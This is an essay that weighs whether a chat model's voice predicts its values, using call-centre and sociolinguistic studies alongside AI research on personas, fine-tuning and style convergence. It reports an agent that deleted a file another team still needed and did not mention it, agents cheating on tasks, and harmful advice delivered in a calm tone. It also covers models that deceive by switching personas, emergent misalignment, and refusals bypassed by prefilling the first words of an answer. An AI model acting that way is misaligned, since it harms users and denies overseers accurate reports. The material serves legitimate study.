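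The prompt matters as much as the reply. If the user had asked for a pep talk before a meeting with investors, the careful character might also call the plan brilliant with probability 0.8. Both characters would then be equally likely to give the reply, so the pleaser's weight would stay at 0.1. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The participants who exaggerated for money are a rough human parallel. They had an obvious reason other than belief for what they said, and saying it had no effect on their memories. The mechanisms are very different, but in both cases the effect of saying something depends on why the speaker would have said it.

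This theory makes some odd behaviour by chat models easier to explain. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Probably no one trained the model to say it wore a blazer. But popular science writers have bodies and helpful salespeople often wear ties, so a model that continues text in their voices can easily claim these traits too. The theory also offers an explanation of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

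Bayes' rule is an idealisation of this process. Training adjusts millions or billions of parameters in small steps, and nothing guarantees that the result matches the formula. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence. They cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, which goes beyond reweighting existing characters.

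A bigger weakness is that nobody has measured the probabilities the rule uses. If praise for a mediocre business plan turned a model into a general flatterer, a supporter of the theory could say that flatterers give such praise. If the model didn't change, the supporter could say that plenty of honest people are polite about business plans. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to estimate how closely two habits go together in the pretraining data and predict the size of the effect before training the model.

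### Evidence from inside the network

Other evidence for the theory comes from *interpretability*, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that breaks activations down into many patterns like the ones Templeton's team found for sycophancy and sarcasm. Researchers call these patterns "features", and few of them are active at any moment.

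An autoencoder trained on a base model's activations usually works well on the same model after post-training, which suggests post-training mostly reuses existing concepts. Templeton's team also found that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and for computer-controlled video game characters, are often active during a model's conversations with users. The Assistant seems to be partly a collection of characters from the model's pretraining data.

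In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues studied *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They found the direction for a trait by taking the average activations in replies that showed the trait and subtracting the average in replies that did not:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding the sycophancy vector to a model's activations makes the model more sycophantic. Chen's team obtained similar results for "evil" and for a tendency to make things up. Some of these vectors break down into narrower features that also respond to pretraining text. The evil vector, for example, includes features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories.

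The most useful finding for this theory is that a system prompt, a few examples in the conversation, or a set of training data can all move a model along the same directions. A system prompt that describes a flatterer is plainly an instruction to play a character. If fine-tuning on flattering replies shifts the model the same way, fine-tuning probably works at least partly by changing the character. Christina Lu and colleagues also found a direction, the "Assistant Axis", that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters and exists even in base models.

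Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias in this evidence. Researchers may recognise concepts that a model learned from human writing more easily than anything it developed in post-training, in which case studies would overestimate reuse. Some features appear only after post-training. Minder and colleagues estimate that these make up under 1% of features in the models they examined, but they often relate to behaviour relevant here, including refusals and responses to false information.

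None of these findings isolates tone. The replies that strengthen a sycophancy vector are flattering in both content and tone, and either might be responsible. Researchers have since tried to test tone alone by training a model to sound warmer while keeping the content of its answers the same.

### One voice, several possible characters

The biggest problem for this view is that very different people can share a voice. A kind teacher and a flatterer both sound warm. The strategists Cohn met were "unusually endowed with charm, humor, intelligence, concern, and decency", and some of them disagreed about nuclear weapons. If the assistant register suits characters with different values, learning it doesn't determine which values a model ends up with.

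Bayes' rule helps show how much damage this does. The table has three characters, again with invented numbers. The kind teacher and the pleaser would each write a given warm reply 80% of the time, and the blunt expert 10%. In the last column, the warm reply also corrects a mistake by the user. The teacher and the expert would correct it 90% of the time and the pleaser 30%, whatever their tone.

| Character | Weight before training | After a warm reply | After a warm reply that corrects the user |
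|---|---|---|---|
| Kind teacher | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Blunt expert | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pleaser | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The teacher and the pleaser are equally likely to write warmly, so the teacher is still five times as likely as the pleaser after the warm reply. The pleaser nevertheless becomes more likely than before, because the blunt expert has lost most of its probability. A change of tone can therefore shift a model's values even if most people who use that tone are honest. The size of the shift depends on which characters the tone makes less likely.

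A warm correction instead leaves the people-pleasing character with less weight than it had at the start. If the theory is right, a developer who wants a warm and honest model should include plenty of training examples in which the Assistant is warm while telling people they are wrong. The link between voice and values is then a default that other training can override, so an observer who knows only that a model sounds warm can't tell which kind of training it had.

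Marks and colleagues give an example in which two replies in much the same voice should have different effects. Companies often want a model to keep its system prompt confidential. A developer could train it to answer "I don't know" when a user asks about the prompt, or to answer "I can't say". Both replies are short and polite and keep the secret, but the first is a lie. They predict that training on the first would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, so they recommend the second.

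Even a sincere-sounding voice may suggest an insincere character. Marks and colleagues worry that a model trained to deny that it has any moral status might come to represent the Assistant as someone who believes otherwise and is lying under pressure. Constant eagerness to help could have a similar effect, because a contented assistant would write that way, but so would a resentful one who had learned to hide the resentment. Which character the model learns presumably depends on which is more common in similar text, and on everything else its training implies about the Assistant.

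### Whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour

Even if a voice did bring exactly one character with it, it would be a poor guide to behaviour if something other than the character controlled what the model did. Marks and colleagues leave open whether something else does. They also leave open whether their theory will hold as companies do more post-training, which could give a model goals that don't belong to any character.

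The network could relate to the Assistant in a range of ways. At one end, the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. AI researchers call this agent a "shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Between these possibilities, post-training creates a "router", a fairly simple mechanism that selects which character speaks.

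The router matters most for the question of voice because it could make a model deceptive without any deceptive character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the Olympics, but the user is still deceived. If Alice and Bob both wrote in the assistant register, the user would have no way to notice the switch.

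The experiments that Marks and colleagues describe don't settle which view is right. In one, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user to complete. The user was about to flip a coin to decide whether Claude would calculate a probability involving dice (heads) or write a program to help poison a city's water (tails). Claude was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, but it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In fifty versions with different tasks, Claude consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

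A network that merely predicted text would have no reason to favour either side of a coin. The Assistant's preferences may influence everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired similar preferences of its own. But post-trained models usually behave much like base models outside conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. That is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that pursues its own goals wherever it can.

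Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory did not become a worse guide to behaviour, though they have no measurement to support this. They also think the theory could become much less useful as training changes. A model might then keep the Assistant's voice, which post-training rewards directly, while the Assistant's character explained less of its behaviour.

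## The view that voice and values can be separated

Some researchers think a chat model's voice can be separated from its values, much as many people speak the way their employer wants at work without changing their opinions. On this view, courtesy and tidy lists are skills the model learned for a job, and they are distinct from how it acts when aims conflict.

### Speaking in a style someone else designed

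In *Styling the worker*, Cameron (2000) examined British call centres that handled services such as rail bookings, car insurance claims and directory enquiries. Their managers prescribed how operators should sound as well as what they should say. One checklist included answering the phone "with a smile". The directory enquiries manual required operators to sound as if they had been waiting all day for each call, and to deal with it within 32 seconds.

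Most research on style concerns people who choose their own, but Cameron points out that in the call centres, managers or consultants designed the style, operators spoke in it, and supervisors secretly listened in to check. Some operators admitted putting the supervisor's requirements before the caller's, because the supervisor's opinion had quicker consequences. Those who criticised the system mostly complained that the persona was artificial and sometimes extremely subservient. To find it fake, they must have had some attitude of their own to compare it with.

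Listeners can easily misread a style like this. In 1998, women working at Safeway supermarkets in California complained that male customers mistook the company's required friendliness for romantic interest.

Cameron interviewed only six operators and did not measure how closely they followed the rules. Her impression was that compliance varied and was probably higher when operators assumed someone was monitoring them. Speakers may therefore drop a required voice once nobody enforces it.

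The sociologist Arlie Hochschild had already described two ways of meeting such demands in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study mainly of flight attendants at Delta Air Lines. In *surface acting*, workers change only what they display, and know that they feel something else. In *deep acting*, they try to change what they feel so that the display follows. Delta's trainers encouraged deep acting by asking attendants to imagine the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as guests. Cameron quotes similar advice from a management consultant, David Freemantle, who tells staff dealing with a cold customer to convince themselves that there is "a warm, caring, loving human being" underneath.

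Surface acting is the best human evidence that voice and values can be separated, and deep acting is evidence against it, because the worker comes to feel more kindly. Even then, the change may be limited, since attendants who have made themselves feel sympathy for a drunk passenger can still refuse to serve another drink.

The comparison with chat models has a weak point. Call-centre operators had values before they took the job and a life outside it, whereas training a chat model as an assistant adjusts the same parameters that produce everything else it does. The argument for separation is therefore stronger if most of what matters in a model is there before that training starts, which is roughly what one group of researchers proposed in 2023.

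### How much a thousand examples can teach

In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

To test this, they fine-tuned a Llama base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts and answers. Most came from forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote others in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

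Later in 2023, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The Llama 2 base model ranked the chat version's token first at about 78% of positions in the chat version's answers. Many of the tokens that changed most were stylistic, such as transitions and disclaimers.

A count like this can make post-training look more superficial than it is. If someone asks for help with a poisoning, an answer that begins "Sure" and one that begins "Sorry" differ at first by a single token, but that token may determine whether the model helps. The *LIMA* model's refusals are better evidence for separation, because fine-tuning on a thousand examples gave it a convincing assistant's voice without making its refusals dependable. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten that had malicious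 intent.

Refusals can also be shallow in models with much more training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that chat models would often complete a harmful answer if an attacker supplied its first few words. They also found that base models often refused when their answer began with a phrase like "I cannot". But the researchers made refusals more robust by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so the shallowness came partly from how developers had trained the models.

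The broader hypothesis has not held up so well. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples. A handful was enough to teach the style, but performance in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept improving as they added more. So post-training can teach style with few examples, as Zhou and colleagues thought, but it can also teach much more than style.

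### Copying ChatGPT's manner

Another study from 2023 reached a similar conclusion. After ChatGPT's release, many developers tried to build a cheap equivalent by fine-tuning open models on its replies. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of up to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and other skills, the imitations barely closed the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in the copied data. They had learned to sound fluent, confident and well organised, but still got facts wrong.

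Manner and accuracy separated here because manner was easier to learn, not because anyone set out to separate them. But accuracy depends on knowledge as well as values, and a small model can't report facts it never learned, however honest its character.

The misplaced confidence is more relevant to values. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that training a model to give answers it has no knowledge of teaches it to guess. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found support for this in 2024: models that learned unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning became more likely to make mistakes about facts they had learned earlier. If Schulman is right, a model that copies the voice of a better-informed speaker can acquire a lower standard of truthfulness along with the voice, because it learns to make claims with more confidence than its knowledge supports.

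The imitation models also produced less toxic text than their base models, as ChatGPT does, so they picked up some of its behavior as well as its style.

Later developers have had much more success with imitation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, and the small models became far better at mathematics. The 2023 imitations had learned mainly from finished chat replies, which show little of the reasoning behind them. A model gains more from imitation when more of the substance is visible in the text it copies.

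### Harmful advice in four styles

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to separate style from conduct. They trained a model on answers that combined a distinctive style with harmful advice, and wanted it to keep the style without the harmful tendency. This is a demanding test because the harm can spread to unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

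In an existing method, *inoculation prompting*, researchers instruct the model to give dangerous advice during training, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The instruction provides a reason for the harmful answers other than bad character, much as a request for a pep talk provides a reason for praising a mediocre business plan. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the instruction with a *neologism*, a new token with no meaning until the model learned one.

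The researchers started with Nemotron 3 Super, a base model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters. They trained it on about 300 million tokens of invented documents about AI systems that behave dangerously in a special mode, named by the new token, and normally everywhere else. This stage is called *midtraining* because it falls between pretraining and post-training. Next, they trained the model on 200,000 ordinary chat conversations that did not mention the token. They then fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing harmful advice on medicine, money and extreme sports, each with the token in the system prompt. Finally, they tested the model without the token.

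They repeated the last stage with the original harmful answers and four rewrites of them. In one conversation, a parent asks for the safest way to save for college fees, and the answer recommends obscure cryptocurrencies. The Shakespearean rewrite begins "Thou shouldst consider investing in cryptocurrency".

| Style | Method of rewriting | Method of detection | Use of the style without the token, compared with inoculation prompting |
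|---|---|---|---|
| German | Translation by GPT-4o-mini | Language-detection program | Similar |
| Capitals | Automatic conversion | Simple automatic check | Lower |
| Shakespearean | Rewriting by GPT-4o-mini | Judgement by a language model | Similar |
| Poetic | Rhyming version by GPT-4o-mini | Judgement by a language model | Lower |

All four styles carried over to the model's answers when the token was absent, but much of the harmful behavior did not. On new questions like those in the harmful data, the model misbehaved 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no midtraining. On a range of other tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. These are averages over all five versions, so they can't show whether harmful behavior was harder to suppress in one style than in another.

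Putting the token back made harmful answers rise sharply, while the styles became only slightly more common. On a personality questionnaire, the model's scores for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism went from low to near the top of the scale. The Shakespearean model therefore had two very different characters with much the same voice, and a user who judged it by style would probably have missed the switch. This shows that a style needn't determine which persona a model adopts. It doesn't refute the persona selection model, since the token may well have selected a different persona.

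The separation was far from complete. Misbehaviour on questions similar to the training data rose from 21% to 38% when the system prompt mentioned a "sandbox mode" without using the token, and the ordinary English word "quarantine" raised it to 51%. The method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and it helped mainly with the unrelated tests on a 550-billion-parameter one. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the unrelated tests. Midtraining documents in which the special mode makes an AI talk constantly about baking also reduced the harm somewhat, so part of the effect came from simply having a special mode.

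The styles were also easy. Nemotron's pretraining data already included German, and probably plenty of verse, so the model only had to select a style it had learned. None of the four styles was the assistant register, whose compliments and offers of help are much more closely related to values than capital letters are.

In a further experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. They rewarded dangerous advice together with obedience to arbitrary formatting rules, such as ending every sentence with the word "conference". The model's skill at following the rules carried over without the token, but harmful answers also became more common when the test questions included formatting rules. Formatting has no natural connection with bad advice, but the model had learned to associate them because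 they occurred together in training. With inoculation prompting, adding the rules made hardly any difference.

### Cheating rates across chat models

Differences between models on the market could also support separation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the start-up launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. The measure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

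The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. These figures concern values in the most useful sense, because the agent has to choose between finishing a task and doing it properly.

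If all 20 models sound like the same courteous assistant, their voice is almost useless for predicting whether they cheat. But nobody has measured how alike they sound. The corpus studies that found a shared grammar looked at older models and also found differences between model families.

Google's models offer the most suggestive comparison, because models from one family often write alike. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Flash belongs to an earlier generation, and its style may differ too. It may also have cheated more because the tasks were harder for it, rather than because it was less disposed to do them honestly.

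A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could score replies from all 20 models on Biber's dimensions and check whether the models that write most alike also cheat at similar rates. They would need to include what the models write during the tasks, since an agent deleting files may write little except commands and short notes.

### Separation by design and by default

The main objection to this view is that voice and values normally go together, even if engineers can separate them. A skilled actor can deliver a cruel speech without being cruel, but cruel talk at home is still a reason to avoid someone. O'Brien and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of tokens of special documents to keep a style while holding back the harm. A developer who didn't do the same might get the values along with the voice.

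This is a fair criticism of the neologism experiment as evidence about ordinary chat models. However, the comparison models don't show that voice and values are linked either. They learned to give harmful advice by training on examples of it, and presumably would have done so in any style. To test whether a style brings values with it by default, researchers have to train a model on harmless content in that style and see whether its choices change.

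The 2023 studies are better evidence about defaults because the researchers weren't trying to separate voice from values. The *LIMA* model acquired the voice but refused requests inconsistently, while the imitation models acquired the voice and became less toxic but didn't gain the accuracy. One explanation is that a model tends to pick up a trait along with the voice when the trait shows in the wording, as rudeness does. It is less likely to do so when the trait depends on knowledge or on what an agent does out of the user's sight, such as cheating on a storage task. This is only a guess from a few studies of rather different things.

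The possibility of separating voice from values matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a model. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented documents, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, which can be signs of a heart attack. The AI calmly recommends rest, ibuprofen and ice, and suggests watching the symptoms for a few days. Its reply sounds like a sensible health leaflet. A malicious or careless developer could train a model to write like that, and the user would get no warning from its tone.

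### The assistant as a mask

A cartoon that spread quickly among AI researchers takes the separation much further. In late 2022 a Twitter user drew a language model as a shoggoth wearing a small smiley-face mask, which represented the training that makes the model pleasant.

The cartoon combines the idea that a model's manner is a poor guide to its conduct with the independent idea that the manner hides something with aims of its own. The case for separating voice from values depends only on the first. A call-centre operator who hates the script has a self behind the voice, but training could produce a model whose voice doesn't match its conduct, without any hidden self.

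The coin-flip experiment also counts a little against the hidden monster, since a mask worn for users shouldn't affect what Claude writes in a user's place. Before O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their model on harmful advice, telling it that it was in a quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode had no effect. It misbehaved on 0% of the advice questions and 2% of the other tests, the same as under the ordinary prompt. These prompts brought out harmful behaviour only after the researchers had trained it in, so the prompts did not expose a monster that was there all along.

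Defenders of the cartoon could reply that a few prompts are a weak test, and that a capable hidden agent would not reveal itself so easily. That is possible, but the same could be said of almost any reassuring result. The mask picture also fits the experiment badly because taking off a mask should remove the pleasant manner and expose the character underneath, whereas putting the token back into the prompt changed the character without changing the style.

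## The view that the voice follows the listener

A barrister who goes from court to the pub changes listeners as well as surroundings. *Language style as audience design* (1984), by the sociolinguist Allan Bell, argues that people choose a style mainly in response to their listeners. If chat models do something similar, a steady voice may reveal more about a model's users than about its character.

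### Four kinds of listener

When Bell wrote, most sociolinguists who studied style accepted William Labov's explanation that people speak more formally the more attention they pay to their own speech. Labov's main evidence was an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl, who played noise through earphones so that speakers couldn't hear themselves, and had them face away from the interviewer some of the time. Bell went back to the figures for one speaker. The noise had no consistent effect on how often he used the standard pronunciation of "th" in words like "thing". It lowered the rate by 10 percentage points when he faced the interviewer and raised it by 5 when he didn't. Facing away lowered the rate by 24 points without the noise and by 9 with it. For the "th" in words like "them", the noise mattered more than facing away. This is thin, mixed evidence from one man, but Labov's explanation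 gives no obvious reason why losing sight of the listener should matter so much.

Bell sorts listeners by whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as part of the conversation, and is talking to them. All three are true of an *addressee*. An *auditor*, such as a colleague sitting in on a meeting, is part of the conversation, but the speaker isn't talking to them. An *overhearer*, such as a diner at the next table, is someone the speaker knows about but hasn't included. The speaker doesn't know about an *eavesdropper*, who therefore can't affect the speaker's style.

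The influence of a listener should shrink with each step away from the speaker. Derek Bickerton's recordings of a Hawaiian man nicknamed Sailor fit this prediction. On three features of grammar, Sailor shifted towards standard English by an average of 62 percentage points when he talked to the researcher instead of a friend. The shift was 29 points when the researcher joined a group of Sailor's friends. Bell wondered whether the effect halves at every step, but called this "pure supposition".

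Speakers can also misjudge who is listening. In 1976, while running for president, Jimmy Carter used words like "screw" when he talked about lust with an interviewer from *Playboy*. His language suited the interviewer and probably the magazine's readers, but it offended religious supporters who would not have read the magazine.

These are all *responsive* shifts, in which the situation changes and the speaker adjusts. In an *initiative* shift, the speaker changes style first and the situation changes as a result. For instance, Norwegian villagers chatting in their local dialect sometimes switched briefly to standard Norwegian to win an argument. The standard language carried authority because the villagers normally heard it from outsiders and officials, who did not have to be present for the switch to have this effect. Bell calls this *referee design*, in which a speaker shifts towards an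 absent group whose opinion or identity matters to them.

### Newsreaders, a travel agent and a teenager

Bell got the idea from New Zealand radio. The public broadcaster ran two stations from the same studios with the same newsreaders. YA, the national station, had a higher-status audience than ZB, a local station. Bell counted how often four newsreaders pronounced the "t" between vowels almost as a "d", so that "writer" sounds like "rider". In New Zealand, this pronunciation is informal and a little American. All four did it more on ZB. The speaker, the studio and the kind of news were the same on both stations, so the audience is the obvious explanation.

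The newsreaders did more than imitate their audiences. On YA they moved towards Received Pronunciation, which YA's listeners thought right for the news but mostly didn't speak. The four also sounded more alike on each station than four individuals normally would, which Bell attributes to a house style.

Nikolas Coupland recorded an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency who came closer to imitating her listeners. He grouped her clients by occupation and measured the same "t". The clients' rate of the informal pronunciation ranged from 0% among professionals to 80% among unskilled workers. Hers was 26% with professionals, 12% with the next group down, and 67% with unskilled workers. Bell took her speech to clients of her own class as a baseline and calculated that, across four features of pronunciation, she moved on average about 55% of the way towards the speech of clients in the three lower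 classes. Her shifts with the two higher classes were small, and half of them were away from the clients' speech. Bell points out that her job was to win business, but this explains her shifts with the lower classes better than those with the higher classes, whose business she also had to win.

The social psychologist Howard Giles had already developed *accommodation theory* to explain such adjustments. He originally proposed that people converge on a listener's way of speaking to win approval and diverge from it to mark a difference. Giles and Philip Smith found in 1979 that speakers can also converge so much that listeners find them patronising or ingratiating.

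The best-known test of Bell's theory came from John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox, who in 1994 compared interviews with an African American teenager they called Foxy Boston. Among other features, they counted how often she left out "is" or "are", as in "she nice". *You Know My Steez* reports that she left the verb out 70% of the time (197 of 283 chances) with a familiar Black interviewer and 40% of the time (70 of 176) with an unfamiliar White one. That is a large change in one person's grammar, but the interviewers differed in both race and familiarity, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. *You Know My Steez* took up this problem with a study designed to isolate the effects of race, gender and knowledge of hip-hop culture. Foxy's speech also varied with the topic of conversation. Bell explains such effects by proposing that people associate topics with the listeners they usually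 discuss them with, though he now regards this as one of his more tentative proposals.

### Style as self-presentation

Coupland later became one of Bell's most thorough critics. In his later textbook *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell counts eight objections in Coupland's 2007 book *Style*. One is that Bell argues by elimination in the newsreader study, attributing to the audience whatever the other factors can't explain. Another is that he doesn't distinguish designing speech *for* an audience from *responding* to one. Coupland also thinks the theory gives speakers too little creative freedom. A YA newsreader might be presenting herself as a serious journalist, whoever is listening. *Script design in the media* (Cutillas-Espinosa and Hernández-Campoy, 2007) similarly uses the professional norms of radio talk to explain a presenter's voice.

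The findings of Natalie Schilling-Estes's 2004 analysis of a single conversation between an African American and a Lumbee Indian are harder for the original theory to explain. The two speakers' styles converged at some stages and diverged at others, as they took different positions towards each other and what they were discussing. Each had the same listener throughout, so a change of listener can't account for the changes in style.

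Bell has accepted part of this criticism. In 1984 he treated referee design as something of an add-on, for cases where audience design failed. In a 2001 revision he argued that people do both all the time, responding to their listeners while positioning themselves in relation to other groups. He still holds that initiative shifts depend on responsive ones, because a style can only evoke associations it has already acquired. The revised theory is more realistic but harder to refute, because a shift towards the listener counts as audience design and a shift away can count as referee design.

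### The audiences of a chat model

A chat model's addressee is the user. The company that deploys the model, such as a bank that puts it on its website, writes the system prompt and may read the transcripts, so the company is something like an auditor. Bell gives station managers the same role in broadcasting.

The raters who judge a model's replies during post-training are harder to place in Bell's theory, because they are an audience during training but are gone when the model replies to a user. Their nearest equivalent is an absent reference group, like the speakers of Received Pronunciation whom the YA newsreaders had in mind. Unlike the model, though, the newsreaders could presumably have chosen another group to imitate.

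Labov's study of three New York department stores suggests how a model might combine these audiences. Labov asked the staff for directions and noted whether they pronounced their "r"s. Their speech varied about twice as much between stores as it did by age or race, and it matched the status of each store's usual customers, even though Labov was the customer every time. Bell interprets this to mean that sales staff speak to an ideal customer in a brief encounter and adjust to the real one only if the conversation lasts.

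The assistant register could be a house style of this sort, designed for whatever user the raters imagined. If so, a model should start every conversation in much the same voice and adapt it to the actual user over the following turns.

### Measuring convergence in ChatGPT conversations

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked for such movement in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, with between two and ten exchanges in each conversation. The measure of convergence, which Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee devised in 2011, is

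convergence = P(reply has the feature | user's message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose there are 100 exchanges, and the user's message contains a negative word such as "not" or "never" in 40 of them. The reply contains one in 30 of those 40 exchanges and in 24 of the other 60. Replies therefore have a negative word 75% of the time when the user's message has one and 54% of the time overall, which gives a score of 0.75 − 0.54 = 0.21. A score of zero would mean that the user's choice made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the model tended to use negative words less often when the user had used one. To score the users, Blevins swapped the roles and treated each user's message as a reply to the model.

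Blevins calculated scores for nine classes of function words and for 100 common nouns, and calculated the same scores for two collections of conversations between people for comparison. DailyDialog contains everyday dialogues, and the Ubuntu collection contains online technical support for an operating system. The table gives the results for English.

| Who is replying | Function words (average) | Negative words | Nouns |
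|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | .068 | .213 | .442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| People in DailyDialog | .036 | −.005 | .132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | .022 | .012 | .104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | .020 | .011 | .103 |

ChatGPT converged on its users about twice as much as they converged on it for function words, and about three times as much for nouns. Users converged on ChatGPT roughly as much as people converge on each other. The same imbalance appeared in all eight languages. ChatGPT's average convergence score for function words ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian, and the users' average from .016 in Chinese to .052 in Italian.

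Contrary to the department-store prediction, ChatGPT showed no general tendency to start in a house style and then adapt more to the user. Blevins fitted 32 trend lines, for two kinds of speaker and two kinds of word in eight languages. Ten were statistically significant, which is more than chance would produce, but they went in both directions. In Russian, both ChatGPT and its users converged more on function words as the conversation went on, and in Portuguese both converged less. Blevins notes that a constant rate of convergence can still bring two people's language closer over a whole conversation.

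Some of the imbalance may have little to do with style. If a user asks how to cut energy bills, the answer will almost certainly contain the word "energy", so the noun score partly measures staying on topic. Length also affects the scores. Judging by the size of the collections, an English exchange with ChatGPT averaged about 430 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 40 in the Ubuntu conversations. A long message is more likely to contain any given feature, and if it also gets a long reply, the reply will probably contain the feature too. Length can also hide convergence, because if 96% of replies contain "the" or "a" anyway, the score for articles can't exceed .04. The function-word scores are better evidence about style than the noun scores, but neither measures style alone.

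Blevins's data came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. For GPT-4o, Blevins cites a 2026 study of 1,319 English conversations by Pengbo Chen and colleagues, who found a similar imbalance between model and user. Unlike Blevins, they also found that users' personal pronouns came to resemble the model's over time. Florian Kandra and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models also adapt their syntax when they talk to each other. These studies don't establish how far the models of late 2026 converge, and more post-training could have changed that considerably.

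Users seem to adapt their style less than chatbots do. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which was friendly and supportive for about half of them and brisk for the rest. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, and the researchers found no sign that either group had adopted its chatbot's overall style. Users' and chatbots' use of particular kinds of word was correlated, most strongly for work-related vocabulary (.425) and numbers (.386), but this could be because both were discussing the same route.

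### Copying the text or adjusting to a listener

A high convergence score doesn't prove that a model represents its listener. Most documents keep a fairly consistent style, so a model that had learned only to continue them would match the style of the preceding text without representing the reader.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, think something like this explains convergence. They took existing dialogues from DailyDialog, radio interviews and film scripts, gave a model at least the first five turns, and had it take over one speaker's part. They could then compare each reply with what the original speaker said and with a random line from the same collection. They tested eight sizes of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, each in base and chat versions.

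The models' replies resembled the preceding turn more than a random line did on nearly every measure, and often matched it more closely than the human replies did. In 79% of the combinations of model and collection, the models' replies had significantly fewer new words than the human ones, and in 62.5% they were significantly closer in length to the preceding turn.

Base models generally converged more than chat models. This supports the copying explanation, because if convergence were a skill for serving users, post-training should have strengthened it. Post-training seems to have given the models habits that don't adjust to the listener. For example, the largest Gemma chat model used conjunctions such as "and" more often than people did, whatever the other speaker had just written. Proper nouns were the exception, as chat models repeated names from the previous turn more than people did,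 while base models repeated them about as often as people.

The simplest version of the copying explanation is wrong, though. On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker whose part it had taken more than the other speaker's. The models kept the two voices apart, but continuing a script well requires that, so the result doesn't show that they were adjusting to what a listener would like.

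Leslie Beebe's experiment with human speakers shows what better evidence would look like. Thai speakers talked to two socially similar native speakers of standard Thai, only one of whom was ethnically Chinese. With the Chinese listener, they shifted towards Chinese-influenced vowels, even though this made them sound less like the listener. They were adjusting to the speech they expected from such a person, not copying what they heard.

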